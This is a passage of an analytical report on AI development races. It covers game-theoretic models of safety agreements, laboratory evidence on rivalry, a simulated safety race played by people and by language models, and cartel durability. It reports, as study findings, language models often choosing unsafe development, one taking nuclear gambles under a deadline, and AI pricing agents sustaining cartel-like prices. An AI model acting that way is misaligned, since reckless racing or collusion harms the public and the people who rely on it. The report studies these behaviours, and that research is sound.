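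The leader benefits because it is sure to finish first, and the follower gets useful technology without paying for research. Both also avoid the accidents that the follower's research would have caused. But when the smaller discoveries are valuable enough that the follower would never drop out on its own, both sides accept only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, they accept if the follower is two discoveries behind. A follower that is only one behind would rather try to overtake, and a leader that is three ahead has too little to fear and would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

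Higher stakes can make this bargain easier to reach. In the same example, if losing the race harms the follower only a quarter as much, the follower would accept at any gap, but the leader no longer would. The leader shares its technology only to avoid a race, so making defeat less harmful can remove its reason to cooperate. A windfall clause could have this side effect, although it would also make the race less dangerous.

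A deal in which the leader pays the follower not to compete can break down. Once the follower stops its research, it falls further behind and may eventually no longer be a threat, at which point the leader would stop paying. A follower that foresees this will start racing before then, so the leader has less reason to pay in the first place. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the follower close enough to resume the race.

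Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can sometimes survive even if the leader can't see whether the follower is doing secret research. This works when transformative AI is probably a long way off, or when accidents are likely or severe, because the follower then gains little by cheating. Motive may be the harder problem for companies, because a follower that wants to be first for its own sake is unlikely to accept second place in exchange for technology.

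### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. One of the two is certain to build AGI first. That country gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller payoff, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c* because of the extra danger.

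Accelerating alone therefore adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a country's expected reward. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c* and a stag hunt if it is less. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the threshold is *c* = 2. The table gives one country's expected payoff on either side of that threshold.

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
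| Neither accelerates | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

RAND's title therefore overstates what its model shows, and so does the title of the August 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. In the post's model too, the race becomes a stag hunt only when the danger is high enough. If a disaster is *k* times as bad as winning is good, the change happens when the chance of disaster reaches 1/(1 + *k*), or 10% in the earlier example, where *k* was 9. The post is partly a reply to a claim that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%. By this formula, the threshold is as high as 50% only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good.

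The disagreement is mainly about payoffs. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, someone builds AGI whatever happens, and the winner gets the prize even if there is a disaster. The harm from the disaster is counted in addition, and its size is left open. In the post, both sides can decline to build, and a disaster replaces the prize. The post also assumes that the disaster would be far worse than victory would be good. The race will look like a prisoner's dilemma to a reader who thinks an accident would be a setback to weigh against trillions of dollars, and probably like a stag hunt to one who thinks it would kill everyone.

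The shared harm from an accident also explains why a stag hunt can still end in a race. If a disaster in the post's model hurt only the side that caused it, then with the same numbers, and with losing as bad as winning is good, each side would refuse to build once the chance of disaster passed 18%, whatever its rival did. When a disaster hurts both sides, holding back doesn't protect a side from a disaster its rival causes. Each side then prefers to build if it expects the other to, as long as disaster isn't certain.

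This may be why a race can continue even when the winner should expect to end up worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view. Both could be right, since racing can be a sensible response to a rival's haste even when neither side should want the race.

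Fear of losing matters less in the post's model than in most arguments for racing. It doesn't affect whether the race is a stag hunt, because that depends only on whether a side would build when its rival doesn't, but it does affect how much each side must trust the other. If the chance of disaster is 20% and losing is as bad as winning is good, a side will hold back if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, it must be at least 71% sure.

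Rivalry makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely in RAND's model too. With a rivalry weight of 0.5, the dividing line in the example rises from a cost of 2 to a cost of 6. Abraham and colleagues assume that the countries agree about the danger. If instead one country puts the cost at 3 and the other at 1, the less worried country will accelerate, and the other then does better by accelerating as well.

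Abraham and colleagues also model a race over several rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn income until it does. If each country commits to one pace for the whole race and *c* is 1, restraint requires the normal pace to bring in more income per round than accelerating alone, by at least 0.25 if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is 20% and by at least 1 if it is 50%. If the countries can instead respond to a breach by accelerating forever, restraint can hold without that extra income, provided that AGI is far enough off and mutual restraint brings in more income than mutual acceleration until it arrives. The threat becomes a weaker deterrent as AGI gets closer.

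RAND and the post both treat restraint as all or nothing, but a company that has promised six weeks of testing can stop after five. In Armstrong's model, a small cut in safety is enough to beat an equal rival and adds only a small risk of disaster, so a company gains by cheating slightly, however terrible the disaster would be. A race that is a stag hunt when companies have only two options can therefore become a prisoner's dilemma when they can choose how much to cut.

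This temptation is weaker when luck helps decide the winner. In Emery-Xu's model, two equal teams that know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 0.5 both stay fully safe if a lead of 0.1 gives at most a 60% chance of winning. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit rises to 98%. So the severity of a shared disaster can deter small breaches as well as large ones, unless a slight lead makes victory almost certain.

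## Laboratory evidence on rivalry and cooperation

A rivalry weight α of 0.1 would make the agreement to test models only slightly more fragile, but a weight of 0.5 would make it much more fragile, so it matters how rivalrous people are. Economists and psychologists have mostly studied rivalry in students and members of the public, who are easier to recruit than chief executives.

### Choosing a smaller income to be ahead

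In the 1990s, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Harvard Magazine reported that 48% preferred the first world. Someone with a constant rivalry weight α would prefer it only if α were at least 0.29.

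Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put a similar question to 1,552 people living in Germany. Of these, 32.8% would rather have 3,000 euros a month while others had 2,000 than 4,000 euros while others had 6,000. This share is smaller than the one at Harvard, although being ahead meant giving up only a quarter of the larger income, which an α of 0.25 was enough to justify. The option to state no preference may explain part of the difference, and a school of public health isn't much like the general population. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose to be ahead, which suggests the question captures concern about standing.

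People care about their relative position in some things more than others, as with Frank's houses and holidays. Only 16.4% of the German respondents made the positional choice for debt. In a Swedish survey quoted in the blog post *Mea Culpa*, people cared a lot about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but not about how their leisure or car safety compared. Frank's arms-race argument depends on this pattern. It is unclear whether AI developers have the same priorities.

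These choices are hypothetical, and *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that people's actual choices show an interest in real income, not relative income. The surveys also can't separate people who enjoy being ahead from people who hate being behind, and only the first group has an extra reason to break an agreement between equals. A German respondent who got no pleasure from a lead would still choose the smaller income if each euro behind felt worse than losing 50 cents.

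### Paying to destroy other people's money

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports an experiment with real money. The 116 participants, mostly students, sat in groups of four and placed bets over ten rounds. Two members of each group, picked by alphabetical order of surname, received more money to bet with and then a gift. They ended up with about £11 on average, and the other two with about £6. Everyone could then anonymously destroy, or "burn", the others' money. Burning a pound cost the burner between 2p and 25p, depending on the session, and earned them nothing.

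Even so, 62.5% of participants burned some of the others' money, and the average participant lost 48.7% of their earnings to burning. A simple rivalry weight doesn't describe this behaviour well. Someone with an α of 0.1 should burn at 5p and stop at 25p, so fewer people should burn as the price rises. Zizzo and Oswald found no such relationship, although people burned smaller amounts when the price reached 25p.

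Other motives clearly played a part. Participants who had received no gift targeted the gifts in particular, destroying roughly one extra unit for each unit that somebody had received undeservedly. Those who had received gifts often expected an attack, and one of them explained, "So I fried them first". This motive is closer to what Hobbes called diffidence, or distrust of others, than to what he called glory, or the desire for reputation.

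Zizzo's later experiment in *Fear the Evil Eye* removed the reason for striking first. After all the participants had decided, he picked one at random and carried out only that person's decision, so anyone whose choice counted was safe from the others. Almost half still burned money, destroying about 23% of the other participants' earnings. Fear of attack therefore can't explain most people's willingness to burn, but resentment of undeserved advantages still might. A developer that thought its competitor had gained its lead unfairly could be a worse partner than its general attitude to competition suggests.

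### Games in which cooperation pays most

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player may defect to earn more or to avoid being exploited, so defection is weak evidence of rivalry. In 1960 J. Sayer Minas, Alvin Scodel and colleagues ran an experiment that removed both reasons. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026) reconstructs the version they called Game H4, which had these payoffs, with the row player's first:

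| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting costs a player 1 and the partner 3, whatever the partner does. A player who understands the game and cares only about money will always cooperate. Defecting makes sense for a player whose α is above one third.

In 72% of plays, at least one of the two players defected. A play needs only one defector to count towards this figure, so it isn't the share of players who were rivalrous. If the two players' choices were independent, each player defected about 47% of the time.

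In the 1960s, Charles McClintock and colleagues used a similar design, which they called the maximising-difference game after the motive it tests. Each player got 6 if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the partner got nothing. A player who expects the partner to cooperate therefore gives up 1 by defecting and gains only a lead of 5. The motive is harder to infer when a player expects the partner to defect, because defecting then doesn't lower their own payoff, and they may do it to deny the partner the 5 or to retaliate. In H4, defecting always lowers the player's own payoff.

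Even H4 doesn't completely isolate the wish to be ahead. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* includes a model of players who don't care about leading but dislike being behind. If being behind by 1 feels as bad as losing 1, such a player will cooperate only when the partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate. Some players may also have misunderstood the rules, since early experimenters didn't routinely check that participants understood them.

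*The Sharing Game* (Kennelly and Fantino, 2007) had 200 students each decide alone, twenty times, between options such as 7 points for themselves and 9 for another player, or 5 for themselves and 3 for the other. The other player made no choices, so the students did not have to guess what that player would do or fear retaliation. As in H4, preferring the smaller payoff every time requires an α above one third.

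The students fell into three clusters. The largest alternated between the options so that both players finished with equal totals. A second cluster always took the larger payoff, and a third always took the smaller one to stay ahead. When points were worth 7 cents each, the third cluster disappeared. Judging by their average earnings, these paid students still chose the smaller payoff about 42% of the time, not much less than the estimated rate of defection in H4. But many of them did so to even out the totals rather than to win, so counting only individual choices would have made a preference for equality look like rivalry.

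The table compares the measures. The middle column gives the lowest constant α that would justify the costly choice, ignoring any other motive.

| Measure | Lowest α | How often people made the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard survey | 0.29 | 48% of people |
| German survey | 0.25 | 33% of people |
| Money burning at Warwick | 0.02 to 0.25 | 62.5% of people |
| Game H4 | 0.33 | about 47% of choices |
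| Sharing Game, for money | 0.33 | about 42% of choices |

These figures are best read as upper limits on how many people have a rivalry weight that large, because dislike of being behind, a sense of injustice and confusion can all lead to the same choices. In the Sharing Game, it also didn't matter whether Kennelly and Fantino described the other player as a student or a computer. It would be odd to resent a computer's earnings, so some of the students were probably just trying to win what looked like a game. Kennelly and Fantino also found that the words "game" and "player" went with more competitive choices.

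### Showing firms what their rivals earn

If comparison drives competition, people should compete harder when they can see their rivals' earnings. Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel tested this in *Bargaining Behavior* (1963), with students playing sellers. Knowing the rival's profits made the results more varied among pairs, with some colluding and others competing hard. Groups of three leaned towards competition.

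The opposite result would also have been plausible, because firms that can see what their rivals do can detect and punish cheating, which should make collusion easier. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000) tested both predictions in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly*. They put 96 participants in Berlin into markets of four firms for 40 periods and paid them according to their own total profits. Participants in some markets learned only the other firms' average action, while those in other markets also saw each rival's action and profit.

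The table gives the results for markets in which firms chose how much to produce, along with three theoretical benchmarks. The results are averages over the last 20 periods.

| | Output per firm | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: firms collude | 49.7 | 151.0 |
| Benchmark: each firm maximises its own profit | 74.5 | 76.5 |
| **Result with rivals' profits hidden** | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| **Result with rivals' profits shown** | 83.4 | 52.2 |
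| Benchmark: each firm maximises its profit relative to its rivals' | 89.4 | 31.8 |

Disclosing rivals' profits moved firms about 60% of the way from ordinary self-interested competition to the outcome expected of firms that care only about relative profit, and nearly 80% of the way by the last five periods. Every group that could see rivals' profits produced more than every group that could not. Firms with hidden profits weren't colluding, so disclosure did not break up any collusion. At the average prices and outputs, a firm's profit was about a quarter lower with disclosure.

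Firms would choose an output of 83.4 if each maximised its own profit minus 0.64 times its rivals' average profit. But they could also have reached that output without rivalry, by copying the most profitable firm. As long as the price is above the cost of production, that is the firm that produces the most, so copying it raises total output and lowers the price. Huck and colleagues prove that such imitation, with occasional mistakes, leads in the long run to the same outcome as maximising relative profit.

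Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, looked more closely at how people learn in markets with three firms. In theory, copying the most successful firm leads to the competitive outcome. Following the exemplary firm, the one whose behaviour would be best for all if everyone adopted it, leads to collusion. Forming beliefs about rivals and responding to them leads to the ordinary self-interested outcome. The experiment had three information conditions, each meant to favour one of these rules, and behaviour largely followed the expected pattern. This makes imitation a credible explanation of the Berlin results, but it doesn't rule out rivalry, since a player who copies the top earner and one who wants to beat them may both raise output.

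A second set of markets in Berlin, where firms chose prices instead of quantities, counts against a fixed rivalry weight. If participants had carried over a weight of 0.64, they would have set prices of about 34. They charged about 41, slightly more than the 39 that purely self-interested firms would charge, and seeing rivals' profits made no significant difference. Imitation doesn't explain this either, because it predicts a price of 32. Huck and colleagues call the contrast "somewhat puzzling". At the least, how rivalrous people appear depends partly on the kind of market.

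Evidence that visible profits hurt cooperation comes from more than one laboratory. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) combined 18 studies of markets with 71 studies of public goods, covering nearly 7,000 participants. In public goods experiments, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. Participants contributed less to the fund and colluded less in the markets when they could see what everyone earned, but they tended to cooperate more when they could see what everyone chose.

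### What brings cooperation back

Many of the most pessimistic results come from short games. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had pairs of students play prisoner's dilemmas 300 times in a row (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1965). Cooperation fell at first, then recovered as the pairs learned that mutual defection was costing them money. In *Nonstructural determinants of behavior in the replicated prisoner's dilemma game*, Messé, Bolt and Sawyer (1971) argued that earlier studies with fewer than 50 rounds, which tended to find little cooperation, were poor models of real conflicts. They found more cooperation among people who received clearer instructions and among people recruited with money instead of course credit.

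Real money seems to help cooperation in other experiments too. In one of the samples in *The effects of reward structure and partner's cooperation upon strategy*, players matched their partner's cooperation or competition only when they were playing for money. When they played for points, perhaps only winning interested them. It is less clear that larger sums help more. McClintock and Steven McNeel found that higher rewards increased cooperation in the maximising-difference game, but Messé and colleagues found no significant effect of the amount in a prisoner's dilemma. The effect of stakes in the billions of dollars is therefore very uncertain.

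Communication also increases cooperation, often by a lot. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* attributes this to players becoming surer, though not certain, that the other will cooperate. Talking should therefore help most when each party is willing to cooperate but doubts that the other will, as in a stag hunt. It should help less with a party that wants to finish ahead, because if that party believes its rival's promise, it learns only that a breach would succeed. The high cooperation after discussion is another sign that strongly rivalrous people are a minority, at least among the students who take part.

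In simple choices about dividing money, Charness and Rabin found that people cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially those of the worst off, than about reducing differences in payoffs. They became less willing to make sacrifices for people who wouldn't do the same. The equalisers in the Sharing Game, by contrast, chose less money for both players to keep their totals level. Such players would be better suited to an agreement between equals than to one that left them behind.

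### From students to firms

These experiments are good at showing cause and effect because they allow more control than any observer of a real industry has. Huck and colleagues held demand and costs constant and changed only what participants could see, so the change in output can reasonably be attributed to that information.

The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over to firms. A student in the Berlin experiment earned about 29 marks for an hour and a half, answered to nobody and would never deal with the same rivals again. A company's managers answer to shareholders who want profits, and their colleagues can talk them out of spite. But the company may also have a founder who has spent ten years trying to beat one particular competitor, or a pay scheme that rewards managers for outperforming other firms. Firms could therefore be more or less rivalrous than students. The experiments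 also leave out much of what makes AI development dangerous, because participants could not build a lasting lead or cause a disaster that hurt everyone.

Huck and colleagues mention one case involving real firms. In October 1993, the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete producers charged, hoping to make the market more competitive. Prices rose by 15 to 20%. The authority had published the firms' choices and not their profits, so the rise fits the pattern that Fiala and Suetens found, although it looks like the reverse of the Berlin result. Higher concrete prices were bad for builders, but a safety agreement depends on the same ability to see that rivals are holding back.

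If the pattern extends to AI, a safety agreement should reveal each developer's conduct but as little as possible about its standing. This is another reason for inspectors to confirm that a company has done its testing without sharing its model's scores or its revenue. This precaution would help whether developers are rivalrous or, as Han and colleagues assume, only imitate whoever is doing best.

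Conduct and standing are also hard to separate in cases other than safety tests. Huck and colleagues point out that participants in their markets could have worked out rivals' profits from rivals' actions, and inspectors enforcing a limit on computing power would similarly need to know how much each company was using. Some information about standing may also be necessary, for instance if the agreement lets a follower catch up before the leader goes on. In those cases, an inspector should probably hold the figures and report only whether each company had kept to the terms, which would be safer. The benefit would be modest where developers already publish their test scores and sales, since rivals can already see who is ahead.

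## Simulated AI races with people and language models

In two studies from 2026, one with people and one with language models, players could build up a lasting lead in a race, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize. The players could not talk to each other or make promises, so neither study tests a safety agreement directly. The studies do show when players choose not to be careful.

### A race for a £2 prize

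*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an online experiment in which each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

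Players also earned points each round, and choosing Unsafe always earned 1.4 more than choosing Safe. Against a Safe rival it earned 2.4 instead of 1, and against an Unsafe rival it earned 2 instead of 0.6. But choosing Unsafe put players who won or tied at risk of a setback at the end, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced half the maximum. Losers faced no setback and kept their round earnings.

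The table gives a player's average earnings, in points, if each player makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Only this player Unsafe | Only this player Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two players do slightly better if both are Unsafe, so they would have no reason to agree on safety. At 60% and 90%, both gain from mutual safety, and a player who is Unsafe throughout against a Safe rival earns less than one who is also Safe. This resembles a stag hunt if players make the same choice every round, but a player can also cheat just once. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe afterwards beats an always-Safe rival by half a step. The chance of a setback is only 10%, so this player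 earns 99.4 points on average instead of 59. Armstrong's model has the same weakness.

### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main regression covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward.

The two preregistered hypotheses were that participants would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would predict their choices in the race. The data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their attitude to risk did not significantly predict their choices.

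Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10%-risk group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That rate differed significantly from the other groups' rates in a direct comparison, but not in the regressions. South Africans made up 69% of the 10%-risk group and 23% of the 60%-risk group, so the lower risk may not fully explain the difference.

The study's main findings are exploratory. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after seeing that the planned tests had failed, and patterns found this way are more likely to be flukes. The most convincing finding is that participants who had just chosen Safe were more likely to choose Unsafe next if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. The rival's Unsafe move raised the log-odds by 0.607 (p = 0.002), enough to turn a 50% chance into 65%. In the type of model they had registered in advance, which allows each pair its own general level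 of Unsafe play, the coefficient is only 0.282 (p = 0.057). People probably did answer Unsafe moves with Unsafe moves, but it is hard to say how strongly.

The evidence that players choose Unsafe more often when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step ahead lowered the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296 (p = 0.048), which would turn a 50% chance into 43%. This estimate controls for each participant's first move. Without that control, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113).

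The relationship also depends on the participant's last move. The table sums the regression coefficients for each combination of last moves. A negative number means players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often.

| Last round | Effect of each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.30 |
| Participant Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Participant Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.17 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.21 |

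Being ahead went with more caution among participants who had just played Safe, but not among those who had just played Unsafe, and this difference is significant (p = 0.011). In simpler regressions that leave out this interaction, the effect of being ahead is slightly positive.

These estimates could also understate the effect of falling behind. Players can get ahead in this race only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival, so reckless players tend to lead. That could hide a real tendency for people to take more risks when they are losing. Testing this would require giving randomly chosen players a head start.

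### Separating standing from money

Even if falling behind does make people less careful, they may be reacting to the money at stake rather than to being behind in itself, because the player who finished behind in this race lost the chance to win a £2 prize.

A player who cared only about money would also be more careful when ahead, so the instrumental motive predicts the same pattern as positional concern. With a maximum risk of 60%, each Unsafe choice in a nine-round race adds 6.7 percentage points to the winner's chance of a setback. A player with a secure lead who chooses Unsafe gains 1.4 points but loses about 7 on average through the added risk. A player too far behind to catch up faces no setback and gains the 1.4 points.

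A control condition could separate the desire to be ahead from the desire for money by paying every player 50 points at the end, whoever was ahead, and applying the setback risk to both players. With a maximum risk of 60%, choosing Unsafe would then lose money on average, whatever the rival did. The experimenter would give one player in each pair a random head start and show the gap to only half of the pairs. If players who knew they were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were equally far behind but did not know it, money could not explain the difference. The maximising-difference game of the 1960s separated the motives in a similar way, but its players could not carry a lead from one round to the next.

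Experiments on other kinds of competition have used similar controls. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, describes contests in which players spend money to raise their chance of winning a prize and don't get the money back. After 30 rounds with a real prize, he asked participants how much they would spend to win a prize of zero. More than 40% still spent something, and those who spent more had tended to spend more on the real prize. Sheremeta concedes that some may have been confused or thought that the experimenter wanted them to bid.

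Rank can also affect how much risk people take even when it doesn't affect their pay. In *Delegated investment decisions and rankings*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2020) put financial professionals in groups of six and ranked them by randomly assigned starting amounts, from $54 down to $31.50. Each then chose between a certain $2.25 and a gamble with a 75% chance of winning $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. The two options are worth the same on average, but only the gamble could lift someone past the next person up. Lower-ranked professionals took more risk, even when investing for clients who had agreed to cover any losses. Their smaller starting amounts are unlikely to explain this, because having less money usually makes people more cautious.

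Experiments on students may understate how much AI executives care about standing, if those executives resemble finance professionals. In *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) compared 657 professionals with 432 students. A ranking that didn't affect pay made underperforming professionals take more risk, whereas students responded to rank only when their pay depended on it.

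### A model fitted to the human data

Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled a population of players who copy one another's strategies, as in Han's earlier work on AI races. The four strategies are always Safe, always Unsafe, tit-for-tat starting with Safe, and tit-for-tat starting with Unsafe.

A player compares strategies with someone else and switches to the other's strategy with probability

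1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in earnings)),

where the difference is how much more the other person's strategy earns. If β is high, players nearly always copy a more successful strategy. If it is close to zero, they switch about half the time, whichever strategy earns more. Players also occasionally pick a strategy at random.

With a β of 2, the model predicts that players will choose Unsafe 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk. The participants' rates were 64%, 56% and 56%. The best fit has a β of 0.01, at which a player who sees someone earning 50 points more copies that person only 62% of the time. The model comes close to the human data only when earnings have almost no effect on whom players copy. Players who chose among the four strategies at random would play Unsafe half the time, which is not far from what the participants did.

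The fit is thus weak evidence for any particular explanation. Fernández Domingos and Han chose the four strategies after seeing how participants behaved. The model supports the idea that people reciprocate, but it can't test whether falling behind makes them reckless, because none of the strategies takes account of who is ahead. An updated version had a modest success in predicting clearer differences at a lower maximum risk. The researchers added the 10% group because of this prediction, and that group did behave differently.

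The model's equilibria are more informative than its fit. Always playing Safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can win with a single Unsafe move. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium is to start Safe and then copy the rival. Against an Unsafe rival, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind for the whole race, so it wins no prize but also avoids a setback. Its payoff is then higher than the winner's. That advantage would shrink in a real AI race if the winner's accident also harmed the loser.

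### Seven language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race, with the same payoffs and levels of risk, each against copies of itself. They then compared the models' first five rounds with those of the human participants, and tested which facts about the race best predicted each player's next move.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of next move |
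|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stood out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% | Maximum risk for two, rival's last move for one |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices depended much less on its rival. For people, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight and the gap between the players for only 14%, which is another reason to doubt that falling behind mainly drove people's choices.

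Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Those choices earn the most between two players who make the same choice in every round. The model's caution at high risk may therefore reflect good calculation rather than a general preference for safety.

People's play also varied much more than any single model's. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. The human participants produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two, both of which began with mutual safety.

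In races with three, four and five players, which covered only the two OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. These figures can't show how the number of competitors affects safety, because the payoffs changed too. If *k* of *N* players choose Safe, the round payoffs are

Safe: 4 / (*k* + 1.5(*N* − *k*)) − 1

Unsafe: 6 / (*k* + 1.5(*N* − *k*)).

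The players share a fixed benefit of 4 points, but each Safe player loses 1 point. If everyone is Safe, each player earns 1 point a round with two players, earns nothing with four, and loses 0.2 points with five. Adding competitors therefore also reduced what each player earned when everyone was Safe.

GPT-5-nano seemed to respond to falling behind, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. The pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker. Leaders then chose Unsafe 63% of the time, and players in last place 50%. Pham and colleagues suspect that this happens because players who choose Unsafe become leaders, a problem that also affects the human data.

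Across the models tested, changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Human participants' attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models may have understood the race much better, but their moves alone can't establish that.

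### Firms and the AI agents that advise them

The human experiment provides limited evidence about firms. Company managers can presumably also respond to a rival's carelessness by becoming careless themselves, and the finance experiments suggest that professionals can care about rank even with clients' money at stake. But the participants were competing for only £2, and the race leaves out shared danger, which is a main reason for AI developers to want an agreement.

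The language models' choices are not evidence about firms' motives. If one sentence about an executive can move a model from nearly always choosing Safe to nearly always choosing Unsafe, its choices mainly reflect its instructions.

The results are more relevant to AI agents that advise companies or act for them. Two companies with identical interests could get opposite recommendations because they use different models, and a company that asks its agent for aggressive advice will probably get it. Other experiments also find large differences between models. *neuralFOMO* (2025) reports that some models maximise their own payoff while others prefer an advantage over their rivals, and that the results depend on the context and the opponent. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was patient in open-ended scenarios but took nuclear gambles under a deadline.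 An agent that normally upholds a safety agreement might therefore behave differently if it expects the race to end soon.

Two cautious agents can also look more dependable than they are. When a model that starts Safe plays its own copy, it rarely meets an Unsafe rival, so we can't tell from its record how it would respond to a breach. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested such responses directly in simulated markets where AI agents set prices. They copied a market mid-run, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's reaction with the rival's behavior in the original. Of nine models that had received instructions but no special training, only one punished the cut.

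Tran and Yu also trained small models against different rivals. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high, but they did not respond when another firm undercut them. Some of those trained against a cheating rival did match price cuts. When paired with their own copies, both kinds earned the same profits, so profits alone would not have distinguished them. A company that wanted an agent to help uphold a safety agreement would similarly need to test how the agent responds when a rival breaks the agreement.

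## Agreements among competing firms in other industries

Cartels, groups of firms that collude to keep prices high, are the best-documented real examples of self-enforcing agreements. They are usually illegal, so no court will enforce their terms.

### How cartels end

In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 years and a maximum of 29. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, an earlier survey of many studies, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) found an average closer to five years, though many cartels collapsed within a year and others lasted for decades.

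Prosecutors in effect chose the 81 cartels. They tend to miss very short-lived cartels, so the average duration is too high for all cartels that firms have attempted. The sample also omits cartels that nobody discovered, some of which may have lasted the longest.

The table groups the cartels by how they ended, leaving out two whose cause of death is unknown.

| How the cartel ended | Cartels | Average life in years |
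|---|---|---|
| Investigation, customer complaint or whistleblower | 49 | 7.8 |
| A member asked for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Competitors outside the cartel grew | 7 | 6.4 |
| Members cheated | 6 | 7.7 |

Cartel members often cheated, but this seldom ended the cartel. Levenstein and Suslow describe many cartels that survived years of intermittent cheating. In their earlier survey of case studies, cheating ended fewer than 10% of cartel episodes, while failed bargaining ended about a quarter and new competitors more than a third. Larger statistical studies attribute between 24% and 59% of breakdowns to cheating or disagreement, but they don't separate the two.

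A cartel member that applies for amnesty also commits a drastic breach, since it reports its partners in return for immunity. Some applications arose from disputes over relative position. In a cartel of laminated-tube makers, one firm applied because it wanted to enter the American market, which the agreement had closed to it. A developer that expected to rise might similarly abandon a safety agreement that kept it in second place.

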